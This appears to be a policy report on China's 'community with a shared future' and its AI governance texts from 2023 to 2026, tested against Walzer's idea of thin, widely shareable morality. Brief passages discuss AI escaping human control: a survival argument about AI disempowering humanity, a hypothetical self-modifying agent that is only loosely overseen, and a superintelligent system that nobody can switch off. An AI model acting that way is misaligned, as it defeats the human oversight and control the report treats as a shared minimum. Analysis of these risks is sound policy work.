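# China's "community with a shared future for mankind" as a basis for shared AI safety

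## The Chinese phrase and the difference between thin and thick morality

China's government presents its AI policy as part of building a "community with a shared future for mankind", the Communist Party's name for the goal of its foreign policy. If rival states share only a wish to survive advanced AI, does the phrase express just that wish or something larger?

The phrase is older than China's AI diplomacy, and Chinese officials have also used it for trade, pandemics, nuclear weapons, the oceans and relations with neighbours such as Laos and Cambodia. They brought it into AI policy with the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China published in October 2023. Some Chinese philosophers base their case for a common human interest on tianxia ("all under heaven"), an ancient idea of the whole world as one political order. Western debate usually starts from the concern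 that advanced AI might kill everyone, which no government wants. A Chinese and an American official could therefore both speak of the fate of humanity and agree on a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what each means by it.

### From Taiwan to the state constitution

The Chinese phrase is *renlei mingyun gongtongti* (人类命运共同体). *Renlei* means humankind, *mingyun* means fate or destiny, and *gongtongti* means a community, a body whose members hold something in common. The literal translation is "community of common destiny of humankind".

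According to Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, the Party brought part of the term into its official vocabulary at its 17th National Congress in 2007, to describe the common destiny of the mainland and Taiwan. Hu Jintao, then the Party's general secretary, extended it to all humanity on 8 November 2012, in his report to the 18th Congress. Chen reproduces the passage in *Community of Common Destiny for Mankind*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Party language. Hu asked for awareness that human beings share a common destiny. He said a country should therefore accommodate the legitimate concerns of others while pursuing its own interests, and promote the development of others while developing itself. This is a modest moral demand, roughly the consideration that neighbours owe each other, though it included development from the start.

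Xi Jinping, who succeeded Hu at that congress, took the phrase abroad. In March 2013 he told an audience at the Moscow State Institute of International Relations that people living in one global village had increasingly become a community of common destiny. That October he told a conference on diplomacy with China's neighbours that awareness of the community should take root in their countries, and he linked this to explaining Chinese policy abroad and to the "Chinese dream" of national revival. According to Chen, the phrase grew that year from a remark about interdependence into a programme in which a more active China would bring prosperity to others and help reform global governance. The phrase did not stand out from the rest of the Party's vocabulary until 2015. Echowall, a European site on Chinese politics, tracked how often official media used it and found that use rose in the second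 half of that year, around Xi's speech to the United Nations on 28 September.

The official English translation changed from "common destiny" or "shared destiny" in 2013 to "Community of Shared Future for Mankind" in the title of the 2015 UN speech. Chen also dates the switch to around 2017, but the speech supports the earlier date. Chen infers that translators dropped "destiny" because it suggests inevitability, and foreign listeners might hear expansionism in talk of co-prosperity, a word tainted in Asia by Japan's wartime "Co-Prosperity Sphere". Chen cites no official reason. The Chinese words stayed the same, and Chen thinks "future" translates them poorly. Tobin (2018), in the *Texas National Security Review*, likewise contrasted the soft official English with the strategic purpose behind the Chinese.

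The choice between "fate" and "future" has some bearing on AI. Passengers on a sinking ship share a fate whether or not they agree about anything, but people have to plan a shared future, and they can disagree about the plan. Official translators have since translated the same Chinese term in several ways, as "for mankind", "for humanity" and "a global community of shared future".

The Chinese Communist Party added the phrase to its own constitution on 24 October 2017. Its *Resolution on Amending the CCP Constitution* (2017) lists the phrase beside the pursuit of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure building abroad. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, added the phrase to the state constitution on 11 March 2018, in an amendment passed by 2,958 votes to two, with three abstentions.

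Legislators put the phrase in the twelfth paragraph of the constitution's preamble. NPC Observer's bilingual *Annotated Translation* (2018) shows it in a sentence that commits China to five older principles of foreign policy: mutual respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. Opposition to imperialism, hegemonism and colonialism comes straight after. So a Chinese diplomat who uses the phrase is using constitutional language that appears alongside sovereignty and non-interference. NPC Observer notes that Chinese scholars disagree about whether the preamble has legal force. The phrase's political importance is easier to establish. The Center for Strategic Translation's *Community of Common Destiny for All Mankind* opens with a 2018 statement by Yang Jiechi, the Politburo member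 responsible for foreign policy, that building the community was the overall goal of China's foreign affairs work.

### What the Chinese government says the phrase means

The fullest official account is *A Global Community of Shared Future*, a white paper published on 26 September 2023 by the State Council Information Office, the press arm of China's cabinet. It credits the idea to Xi's Moscow speech and leaves Hu out. The white paper opens with survival, saying that the planet faces "immense and unprecedented crises" and that "whether human civilization can survive these has become an existential issue". It describes nuclear war as a sword hanging over humanity, warns that vicious competition or armed conflict will end in self-destruction, and says the world's 190-odd countries are in one big boat. Anyone who read only these passages would take the phrase for an appeal to common survival.

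The office then describes the community as an open, inclusive, clean and beautiful world with lasting peace, universal security and common prosperity. Xi had filled in the content at the UN in 2015 with five proposals, on equal partnerships between states, shared security, inclusive development, exchange between civilizations, and care for nature. In Geneva in 2017 he restated the same subjects as five goals for the world. Few governments would object to any of this in outline.

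They would object to the positions attached to the phrase. The office wants states to seek "partnership rather than alliance", which would be awkward for US allies such as Japan or Poland to sign. It condemns "decoupling" and "derisking", the policies some Western governments use to depend less on Chinese suppliers. It denies that any single model of democracy suits every country, and it sets the community above the "universal values" that, in its account, a handful of Western countries have defined. It counts the global vision of the Communist Party among the roots of the idea, and cites the Party's 2022 congress for the view that building the community is an intrinsic requirement of Chinese modernization. It presents the idea as China's strategy for reforming international governance. AI has a small place in it, under the heading of economic globalization, where the office asks for rules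 that support innovation, guard "the red line of human security", balance the interests of all countries, especially developing ones, and keep technology consistent with human values.

The office also writes that the goal is not to replace one system or civilization with another, and it describes its method as "seeking common ground while reserving differences". It cites parallels from other traditions, including the African philosophy of Ubuntu, Greek thought about the city-state, and proverbs from Russia, Germany and Indonesia. These parallels matter because an idea that many traditions reach separately is a better candidate for common ground than an idea peculiar to one. But the Indonesian saying about sugarcane and lemongrass growing in dense clumps shows only that Indonesians also value cooperation, and it gives them no reason to oppose alliances.

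Between 2021 and 2025 Xi put forward four initiatives that turn the phrase into policy. The Global Development Initiative (2021) is meant to speed up progress on the UN's 2030 development goals, and China backs it with a fund that it says is worth 4 billion US dollars. The Global Security Initiative (2022) promotes dialogue over confrontation and partnership over alliance. The Global Civilization Initiative (2023) concerns the diversity of civilizations and the values China regards as common to them. The Global Governance Initiative (2025) concerns the reform of international institutions. It is separate from the 2023 AI document, which has a similar name.

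The State Council Information Office's white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (17 June 2026) covers the fourth of these initiatives. It describes the four as a complete "action framework", in which each has its own domain, and as an important pillar for building the community. It names five core concepts for global governance: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real actions. It also claims that nearly 160 countries and international organizations support the initiative, but doesn't say what their support commits them to. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, describes the white paper as balancing global ambition with financial restraint.

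The 2026 white paper gives AI more space than the 2023 one did. In it, the office warns that misuse of AI poses new security risks and calls for open governance with equal rights and the UN at the centre. Its firmest statement on danger is that weapon systems should remain under human control at all times and that states should prevent an AI arms race. However, the main text of neither white paper describes AI as something that could itself end humanity. The existential language in the 2023 paper refers to the world's crises in general. Zhao (2026), in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, reports that when officials presented the 2026 paper to journalists, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced faster preparations for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which opened in Shanghai the next month, and Zhou Haibing, an economic planning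 official, spoke of training for developing countries and rejected technological monopolies.

Many analysts outside China read the phrase as a bid for influence. Rolland (2018), in *Beijing's Vision for a Reshaped International Order*, classed it as a *tifa*, a fixed formulation the Party uses to signal its line, and counted more than a hundred appearances in Xi's public speeches since 2012. She read it as expressing a wish for a world order closer to Beijing's interests and status. The Center for Strategic Translation says more bluntly that the aim is to use global interdependence to reshape the international order in China's favour. Chen objects to the phrase because she reads it as placing human rights below sovereignty and development.

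Despite their different tones, these critics and the Chinese government both treat the phrase as a plan for changing how the world is run. They disagree about who would gain. The government says the vision has nothing to do with self-interest, but such assurances from any government are weak evidence.

Chen recounts that in June 2020 India and five Western countries protested against the wording "shared vision for a common future" in a draft UN declaration for the organization's 75th anniversary, saying that it reflected Chinese political phraseology. They objected to the origin of the wording, although the words alone commit nobody to anything.

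### Walzer's distinction

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer supplied the vocabulary for this kind of dispute in *Thick and Thin* (1994). He began with a television picture of marchers in Prague in 1989, some of whom carried signs reading only "Truth" or "Justice". Walzer knew at once what the signs meant and felt that he could have joined the march. The marchers wanted officials to stop lying, and they wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and the privileges of the Party elite. If Walzer and the marchers had later tried to design a health service together, they would have drawn on different histories and might well have disagreed.

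Thin morality is a small set of demands that people with different moral and political outlooks can all accept. Walzer expected it to consist mostly of prohibitions, such as those on murder, torture and tyranny. Thick morality is a full outlook on the good society, rooted in a particular history, culture or doctrine. It includes views on what people owe their parents, how to share out wealth and who has the right to rule.

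The residents of an apartment building might include a devout Catholic, a retired Marxist schoolteacher and a young couple with no interest in either creed. They disagree about religion, noise and how to split the heating bill, but they all agree that nobody may chain the fire exit shut. The Catholic may support this rule because every life is sacred, and the schoolteacher out of solidarity. Now suppose the schoolteacher proposes a charter under which the residents are one family. It includes the fire-exit rule, but it also sets heating charges according to income and commits residents never to criticize how their neighbours bring up children. A resident can reject this charter and still support the fire-exit rule.

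Thin moral demands are few, but people hold them strongly. Walzer also denied that thin morality is a foundation on which each culture later builds. People learn a thick morality first, at home and in a language, and its thin part becomes visible on special occasions, often in a crisis or against a common enemy. The origins of the "community with a shared future" in Party doctrine and Chinese philosophy are a poor argument against it, because on Walzer's account every thin demand comes from a particular thick morality, including the demands Western liberals make. The relevant test is whether other people can accept the demand without accepting the rest of the outlook.

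### The survival argument

The Western counterpart to the Chinese phrase has a much shorter text, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organization in San Francisco. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University also signed. The organizers kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about much else could sign it.

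A single sentence leaves most of the reasoning unstated. Spelled out, and widened from extinction to cases in which people survive but lose the power to direct their own affairs, the survival framing runs like this:

1. Advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently disempower it.
2. Every state, whatever its doctrine, has an interest in preventing that.
3. No state can reliably prevent it alone, since a system that one country builds could do its damage everywhere.
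4. States that share an interest which none of them can secure alone have a reason to cooperate in securing it.
5. Therefore states have a reason to cooperate on preventing AI from killing or permanently disempowering humanity, whatever else divides them.

The list is attractive because it leaves out democracy, development, sovereignty and UN reform, so a Leninist and a libertarian could both accept every line. Its premises can still be disputed. The claim that AI could destroy or disempower humanity is a forecast that many people who work on AI reject. A government in a race has most reason to doubt the claim that no state can manage alone, because it may believe that the safest course is to build the strongest system first and use it to keep others in check. Even the interest in human survival, which seems indisputable, may in practice matter less to a ruling party than its own survival.

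The conclusion is also weak in the logician's sense, meaning that little follows from it. It gives a reason to cooperate but leaves open how much weight that reason carries and what cooperation should involve, such as sharing test results, setting up a hotline or stopping training of the largest models. Someone has to settle those questions, and doing so can bring thick commitments back in.

The 2023 white paper has material for much of this argument. Its phrase "one big boat" expresses both the common interest and the idea that no country can manage alone. But the white paper lacks the claim about AI with which the argument begins.

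### Three tests for thinness

Walzer left no procedure for telling a thin demand from a thick one, and Chinese official texts do not use his terms, so the three tests below are this report's own. They test only whether a demand is thin. A proposal may fail all three and still be just, and a proposal to distribute AI's benefits fairly may well be an example.

Under the content test, a proposal on AI is thin if it requires only human survival and basic human control, meaning that people can still direct, correct and stop the systems they build. A proposal that also obliges its parties to take a position on trade, technology transfer, alliances or forms of government goes beyond what rivals can be presumed to share. Such positions may help safety indirectly, as their defenders often argue. A poor country with no engineers of its own, for example, can hardly monitor a dangerous system. But this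 kind of argument needs evidence, and until it has some, the added demand counts as going beyond thin morality.

A proposal passes the separability test if a government can accept it without accepting the outlook of the government that proposed it. A practical way to check is to cross out the doctrinal words and see whether anyone's obligations change. One example is the joint statement in which the leaders of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Both white papers credit China for it, and in 2023 the State Council Information Office filed it under a "community of shared future on nuclear security". The United States, Russia, Britain and France joined the statement without adopting that label, and the statement means the same without it. By this measure, the phrase India objected to in 2020 was only doctrine, because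 it contained no obligations.

The breach test requires the parties to agree, before anything has gone wrong, on what would count as breaking the agreement. Vague language does the most harm here because everybody can sign it. The 2026 white paper, for example, includes the aim of "AI for good", which no government would oppose. But if asked for an example of a violation, an American official might point to facial recognition in Xinjiang, and a Chinese official to American limits on chip exports. Both would be sincere, but no rule would cover the conduct either one named. The test does not require that violations be easy to detect, but inspectors and satellites can start work only after the parties have settled what they are looking for.

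Suppose two rival powers pledge that only a human being will decide to use a nuclear weapon, which is close to what the American and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024. This pledge easily passes both tests. It passes the content test because it concerns only survival and human control. It leaves out China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which also bears on the balance of forces and on American obligations to allies. The pledge passes the separability test because each side can accept it for its own reasons and ignore the other's. An American may value it because elected leaders should answer for such a decision, and a Chinese general because the Party must command the military.

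Some breaches of the pledge would be easier to identify than others. All parties would agree that a machine launching a missile based on its own reading of radar data breaks it. The case is less clear if a president has six minutes, one recommended option on the screen and no means of checking the software that produced it, because a human being has still, in a sense, decided. The parties would need further wording on how much time and independent information a decision requires, and they could write it without addressing ideology.

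The 2026 white paper also says, more broadly, that all weapon systems should stay under human control at all times. This line does as well as the nuclear pledge on content and separability, but it fails on breach until armies agree on what human control means. If a soldier launches a drone towards an area and the drone then picks its own target there, it is under human control by some armies' definitions but not by others'.

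## What the Global AI Governance Initiative and its successors say

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum. The same day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it part of China's effort to advance the community with a shared future and Xi's global initiatives on development, security and civilization (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The ministry published the full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later.

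China's ambassador to the United Nations then asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text as a General Assembly document, which became A/78/565 (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Zhang filed it under five agenda items, including sustainable development, information security, cybercrime and the treaty that bans biological weapons. The filing shows that China's diplomats wanted AI discussed as a matter of security as well as development, although the text mentions biology only in connection with biodiversity.

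### The opening paragraphs and the word for fate

The Initiative opens with three framing paragraphs. In the first, China describes AI as a new area of human development that brings huge opportunities and "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges", and calls governing it a common task for all countries. The second paragraph, which contains most of the doctrine, commits countries to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a formula from Xi's Global Security Initiative, and to equal emphasis on development and security. It also contains the Initiative's only reference to building a community with a shared future for mankind. In the third, China calls on countries to exchange information, work together to prevent risks and set standards based on broad consensus.

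China (2025) later sent the Chinese and English versions together to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, and they differ in places. In English, the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity". The Chinese wording is graver, *youguan quan renlei mingyun* (攸关全人类命运), or roughly "vitally concerns the fate of all humankind". *Mingyun* ("fate") also appears in the Chinese name of the community, and Chinese speakers know *youguan* from the idiom for a matter of life and death.

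The sentence still falls well short of claiming that AI could kill everyone. Its subject is governance, and a fate can be good or bad. A Chinese official could defend the sentence by pointing to mass unemployment or to the wealth that well-governed AI might bring. The Initiative does not specify the "unpredictable risks", so neither the Chinese nor the English text contains the first premise of the survival framing.

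The Chinese and English texts also differ in what they would require. Both say that companies supplying AI abroad should respect local law, but only the Chinese text adds that they should accept its jurisdiction. The Chinese text opposes using a technological advantage in AI to manipulate opinion, which points to the leading AI powers, while the English text opposes any use of AI for that purpose. The Chinese text also condemns "maliciously" obstructing other countries' AI development and "maliciously" cutting supply chains. The English text omits the adverb and so condemns more. An American official could reply to the Chinese version that limits on chip exports protect national security and involve no malice, but that reply would not work against the English one.

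### The eleven proposals and the three tests

Eleven proposals follow the framing paragraphs. The table paraphrases each one and shows whether it passes the content, separability and breach tests. "Partly" means that one clause passes and another fails.

| Proposal | What China asks for | Content | Separability | Breach | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People-centred AI | AI that raises human wellbeing, keeps society secure, respects people's rights and interests, and helps with climate change and biodiversity | Fails | Passes | Fails | Any government can want this, but wellbeing goes far beyond survival and has no set standard. |
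| 2. Sovereignty | Suppliers obey the law of the countries they sell to; nobody uses AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other states' social systems | Fails | Partly | Partly | A local court can judge whether a supplier broke the law; protecting "social systems" relies on China's doctrine of non-interference. |
| 3. AI for good | Respect for international law and humanity's common values; joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminals; prudence in military uses | Partly | Partly | Fails | Keeping AI from terrorists serves survival, but the list of values is China's own and "prudent" has no agreed limit. |
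| 4. Equal rights to AI | Equal rights to develop and use AI; shared knowledge and open-source technology; no exclusive groups, monopolies or coercive measures | Fails | Partly | Fails | Many countries want access for their own reasons, but the clauses on blocs and coercion adopt China's view of its rivals. |
| 5. Testing and human control | Tests based on levels of risk; explainable, predictable and traceable systems that always remain under human control | Passes | Passes | Fails | It stays close to basic human control, but comes without a threshold, a test or an inspector. |
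| 6. Privacy and data | Laws that protect personal data; no theft, tampering, leaking or illegal collection | Fails | Passes | Partly | Most legal systems punish data theft, but each state defines illegal collection for itself. |
| 7. Non-discrimination | No bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender | Fails | Passes | Fails | Humanity could survive biased software, and states share no measure of bias. |
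| 8. Ethics first | Ethical rules, review bodies and clear responsibilities | Fails | Passes | Fails | Each state can write its own code, so almost any code complies. |
| 9. Wide participation | Decisions by consensus, gradual steps, risk assessment, shared practice, respect for national differences | Partly | Passes | Fails | Risk assessment serves safety, but consensus is a choice about how to run institutions. |
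| 10. Technology for governance | Use of AI to guard against the risks of AI | Passes | Passes | Fails | No doctrine is necessary, but nobody can violate an encouragement. |
| 11. Developing countries | A greater voice, equal opportunities, aid, and talks on a UN institution for AI | Fails | Passes | Fails | Many developing countries make these demands anyway, but China names no sum or deadline. |

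The proposals do best on separability, where eight of the eleven pass outright. The exceptions are the proposals on sovereignty, AI for good and equal rights to AI. Brazilian or Kenyan officials could sign the other eight without having to consider the Chinese Communist Party.

The Initiative does much worse on content. Only its proposals on human control and on technology for governance are limited to survival and basic control. If equal access to AI does make everyone safer, as the Initiative's defenders argue, more of the text belongs in a minimal agreement than the table shows.

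No proposal fully passes the breach test, and few statements of principles would. The failure matters most for human control, which otherwise comes closest to a shared minimum. Suppose a company lets an AI agent rewrite its own software for three days while an engineer receives a summary each morning. One government could cite the Initiative to call this control, because the engineer can press a stop button, while another could cite it to call this a violation, because she cannot check the summaries.

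### Striking out the doctrine

The practical check for separability, crossing out the doctrinal words, also works on the Initiative as a whole.

Deleting the phrase "community with a shared future" removes no duty, and neither does deleting the formula for security or the Belt and Road slogan "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits". Obligations do change with the deletion of the ban on interfering with other countries' social systems and social order, the six values, and the opposition to ideological lines, exclusive groups, monopolies and unilateral coercive measures.

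Equal emphasis on development and security is a borderline case. Many governments would endorse it, but it is a principle of Chinese security policy, and it fixes in advance how much weight safety gets when the two conflict. A government that puts survival first could not accept it, so it is left out as well.

What remains, in paraphrase:

The Global AI Governance Initiative says that AI brings great opportunities and risks that are hard to predict, and that how states govern it will affect the future of humanity. It calls on countries to exchange information, cooperate on technology, prevent risks together and develop standards that most of them can accept. AI should benefit people, keep society secure, respect people's rights and interests, and help with problems such as climate change. Suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use AI to spread disinformation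 or manipulate public opinion. States, especially major powers, should be careful with military uses, and all states should respect international law and keep AI out of the hands of terrorists and criminal organizations. The initiative also says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and should share knowledge and open-source technology. Developers should make systems explainable, predictable, reviewable and traceable, keep them under human control at all times, and match tests to the level of risk. States should protect personal data, prevent discrimination, write ethical rules and define who is responsible for what. They should also monitor the technology, assess its risks, share good practice, decide by consensus and use AI itself to guard against AI risks. Developing countries should have more say and more help, and UN members should discuss creating an international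 institution for AI.

Most of the Initiative reads like a fairly ordinary statement of AI principles, though it includes plenty that a rival might refuse. An American official might object to open-source technology because terrorists can download it, or to decisions by consensus because one state could block them. These objections are about policy rather than Chinese doctrine, and governments with the same ideology have such disagreements too.

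Very little remains after a second round of deletions, based on content. States would exchange information about AI's risks, assess them jointly, keep the technology from terrorists and be careful with military AI. Developers would test systems according to their level of risk, keep them explainable, traceable and under human control, and use AI as a safeguard where it helps.

The deletions show that the demands about control make sense on their own, but nobody knows whether China would sign the shorter text. In negotiations, a government may insist on the clauses that look easiest to cross out. China may care more about ending restrictions on technology than about testing, and may offer testing to get the restrictions lifted.

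### How Chinese academics explained the Initiative

In the first half of 2024, several Chinese academics explained the Initiative to domestic readers on the state-run China Social Sciences Network. Their essays appear together in Lang, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024), *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案* ("Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance").

Lang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences gave the reading closest to the survival framing. She called preventing risk the main purpose of the Initiative, and said the Initiative considers humanity's survival and development along with international security. But her examples of risk were fake news, privacy and intellectual property. She also argued that a country with enough capacity for security can embrace risk and need not fear it. Someone worried about extinction would find this too relaxed, because they fear that nobody might have enough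 capacity. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations stressed the balance between security and development, and warned against a winner-takes-all race.

Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies described the Initiative in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He called it a non-binding, open framework that sets only a bottom line, and said China's purpose was to seek common ground, which is close to thin morality. But he also presented it as a path different from the West's, and as an appeal on behalf of developing countries against a Western monopoly on rule-making. His examples of exclusive Western arrangements included AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. He said the Initiative will help build a new international order and realize the community with a shared future. The Initiative's clauses on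 sovereignty, values and supply chains fit the second description better.

Quan Yan of Guangdong University of Foreign Studies focused mainly on digital equality. She doubted that global rules would mean much if most of the world took no part in writing them. She also argued that effective governance will be limited without ways to verify what algorithms do, and she wanted states to agree on specific areas, such as lethal autonomous weapons, before building a general framework. Quan supports the Initiative, but her complaint resembles the breach test.

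Fei Yanying and Zhao Kai of Dalian University of Technology gave the fullest interpretation of the Initiative. They said it follows the "six insistences", a set of Party principles on how to think and govern, and expresses the character of Chinese civilization. They also called it an important step in raising China's *huayuquan*, its power to shape the terms of debate, and in breaking Western dominance over rules.

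These scholars all wrote for a state-run outlet, where praise for a leader's proposal is customary, and none of them spoke for the government. But while defending the same text, they variously described its purpose as preventing risk, helping poorer countries or increasing China's influence. A foreign government therefore has reason to ask which of these Beijing would put first in a negotiation.

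### The Action Plan of July 2025

The next major text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by the Foreign Ministry, came out of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025) reported that China's premier proposed a global AI cooperation organization, the future WAICO, on the same day. The United Nations' *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025) records that China's representative brought the plan to the Secretary-General's attention four days later.

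The plan has thirteen points, most of which concern development. It calls for clean power, data centres, shared computing standards, high-quality data and the use of AI in industry, farming, health and schools. It calls on leading countries to build joint laboratories and train people in poorer ones. It also includes AI standards on energy and water efficiency, and respect for patents and software copyright, which the Initiative had left out. It supports a UN scientific panel on AI and a regular UN dialogue among governments.

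The tenth point covers AI safety and adds practical measures to the 2023 text, including shared information about threats, emergency response arrangements and more spending on research. Under help for developing countries, China also proposes platforms through which states would recognize one another's safety tests. Such a platform might one day provide a basis for applying the breach test, because states would have to agree on what a safety test measures before accepting a foreign result.

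The action plan omits the community with a shared future, the six values, the sentence on the fate of humanity, and the attack on exclusive groups and coercive measures. Only a milder call to reduce "technology barriers" remains of that attack. The plan also omits terrorists, military AI and the requirement that AI always remain under human control, and lists "controllability" as just one aim among several. It therefore drops much of the doctrine that rivals would object to, but also the demand for human control, which they could most easily share. That demand may be missing because an action plan lists projects, and no project for human control existed yet.

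The 2023 and 2025 texts use the same Chinese terms for the qualities China wants in AI, but the English versions translate them differently. In 2023 China wanted AI to be more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", and in 2025 it wanted "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". The first term, *anquanxing*, comes from *anquan*, which covers both safety and security. The change from "secure" to "safety" could therefore wrongly suggest that officials had moved from worrying about enemies to worrying about accidents.

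The plan's English version contains a smaller mistranslation. It calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity", while the Chinese text states that AI *can also be* one, which expresses a hope. The Chinese also uses *tongqiu gongji* (同球共济), a play on the proverb about people crossing a river in the same boat, with "boat" changed to "globe". The phrase expresses the same idea as the "one big boat" of the 2023 white paper, but the English version has "global solidarity" instead.

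China's submission to the UN commission contains two further documents from 2024, a declaration issued at that year's Shanghai conference and a plan for AI training and aid. Neither uses the phrase "community with a shared future", which appears in only one of the four documents, the Initiative.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai in July 2026

Xi opened the World AI Conference himself on 17 July 2026, before an audience that included UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. In *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* ("Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System for Global AI Governance"), Xi (2026) began by asking how humans should get along with machines that think, and how to keep people secure when algorithms take part in decisions. He then made four observations.

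The first was about openness and growth. Xi called AI a new engine of the world economy and encouraged open-source technology and its use throughout industry.

The second concerned risk. Xi said AI should be a trusted tool for humanity, and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it always under human control. He added that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above others'.

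His third observation, on culture, was that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations and that humanity's common values should shape the values of AI. In the fourth, on global governance, he wanted an important role for the UN and help for the Global South, so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice".

Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Near the end he said the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence is more urgent: the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control (*shikong*, 失控).

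| | Initiative, October 2023 | Action Plan, July 2025 | Keynote, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community with a shared future | Yes | No | No |
| Governance of AI and the fate of humanity | Yes | No | No |
| AI always under human control | Yes, as a task for developers | No, only "controllability" | Yes, as a task for all countries |
| "Loss of control" by name | No | No | Yes |
| Humanity's common values | Yes, as a standard for AI development | No | Yes, as a source of AI's own values |
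| National sovereignty | Yes | Yes | No, but the "uniqueness" of cultures |
| Military uses | Yes | No | No |
| Other countries' restrictions | Against exclusive groups, monopolies and coercive measures | Against technology barriers | Against overstretched claims of national security |
| Help for developing countries | General promise | Laboratories, training, data sets | Training places, cooperation centres, weather warnings |

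Xi's 2026 speech uses the same Chinese words about human control as the 2023 Initiative, but the Initiative assigned the task to research and development organizations, while Xi was addressing states. That is a step towards an obligation that governments could owe one another. Xi also went further on values. In 2023 China wanted the development of AI to conform to the six values, and now Xi wanted people to use them to shape the values of the machines.

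The English text of the speech does not contain "community with a shared future", "extinction" or "existential". The Chinese text lacks the phrase *renlei mingyun gongtongti* and even the word *mingyun*, and it has no term for extinction or human survival. The translators therefore did not soften a stronger original, as they had softened "fate" in 2023.

Xi left the phrase out of his AI speech, but he had not dropped the doctrine. The overseas edition of the *People's Daily* printed the speech on 18 July, and in the same issue it reported a meeting with Guterres in which Xi used the full phrase. He told Guterres that protecting the UN's standing was an important reason for proposing the community and the four global initiatives. He also returned to the image of more than 190 countries on one big ship with a common fate. Xi evidently chose to use the phrase when discussing world order rather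 than AI.

The silence about extinction is also poor evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Xi was opening a trade fair and promoting an industry that he valued at more than a trillion yuan, so he had reasons to avoid the subject. His use of "loss of control" does not prove that he shares the fears behind the survival framing, because the phrase could refer to a superintelligent system that nobody can switch off or to a faulty program that shuts down a power grid. Chinese commentary on the speech tended to emphasize development. Jiang (2026), in *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径*, argued that AI should be a public resource and that a few states should not be able to monopolize it. In CCTV's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026), Xue Lan of Tsinghua University contrasted the speech with Western accounts of an AI race between China and the United States.

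Xi called for human control and for measures against losing it without basing either demand on the community with a shared future, so a listener could accept both and ignore the phrase. But he followed the demand for human control immediately with his criticism of overstretched national security. A government that endorsed the whole second observation would also endorse a complaint that applies to American export controls.

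The conference's own summary, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), repeats Xi's wording on laws, monitoring, early warning and human control almost exactly, but leaves out the sentence on national security and the mention of humanity's common values. In their place, it adds that leading AI companies should fit their models with guardrails and that AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide. A chair's statement carries only the chair's authority, and the delegations from more than 100 countries and international organizations did not sign it. Still, this passage, written for a Chinese-hosted conference, leaves out much the same language as the deletion exercise.

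## "Humanity's common values" and the rejection of universal values

Both the 2023 Initiative and Xi's 2026 speech in Shanghai refer to humanity's common values: peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Xi presented this list to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2015, in the same speech as his five proposals for the community with a shared future. He described the six values as UN goals that the world was far from achieving.

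A European diplomat could endorse all six of "humanity's common values." Yet the Party regards "universal values" (*pushi jiazhi*), a similar-sounding idea, as a threat to its rule. Official writers have spent a decade explaining the difference. The distinction now has practical consequences because Xi wants the six values to shape how AI systems behave.

The Party has also given the list higher official status. In *弘扬全人类共同价值的科学内涵、基本路径和实现机制* ("Promoting humanity's common values"), Yang Liyin of Wuhan University traces the call to "promote" the values to a speech Xi gave in April 2021. The Party added that call to its constitution in October 2022. Yang also considers resisting the Western theory of universal values a main task in promoting the common ones.

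### Document No. 9

In April 2013 the General Office of the Party's Central Committee sent provinces, ministries and the army an internal notice about ideology, which became known as Document No. 9. Mingjing, a Chinese-language magazine in the United States, obtained the text and printed it that September, and ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) provides an English translation. In April 2015 a Beijing court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years in prison for leaking the notice. The magazine article *When China rules the world* points out that her sentence in effect confirmed the document was genuine.

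The General Office listed seven dangerous trends. The first was Western constitutional democracy, which it defined by the separation of powers, competing parties, general elections, independent courts and an army that belongs to the state. The second was universal values, whose supporters it accused of presenting Western freedom, democracy and human rights as valid for everyone at all times, in order to replace socialist values with Western ones. It particularly disliked the claim that the Party's own talk of democracy, freedom and justice was a victory for universal values.

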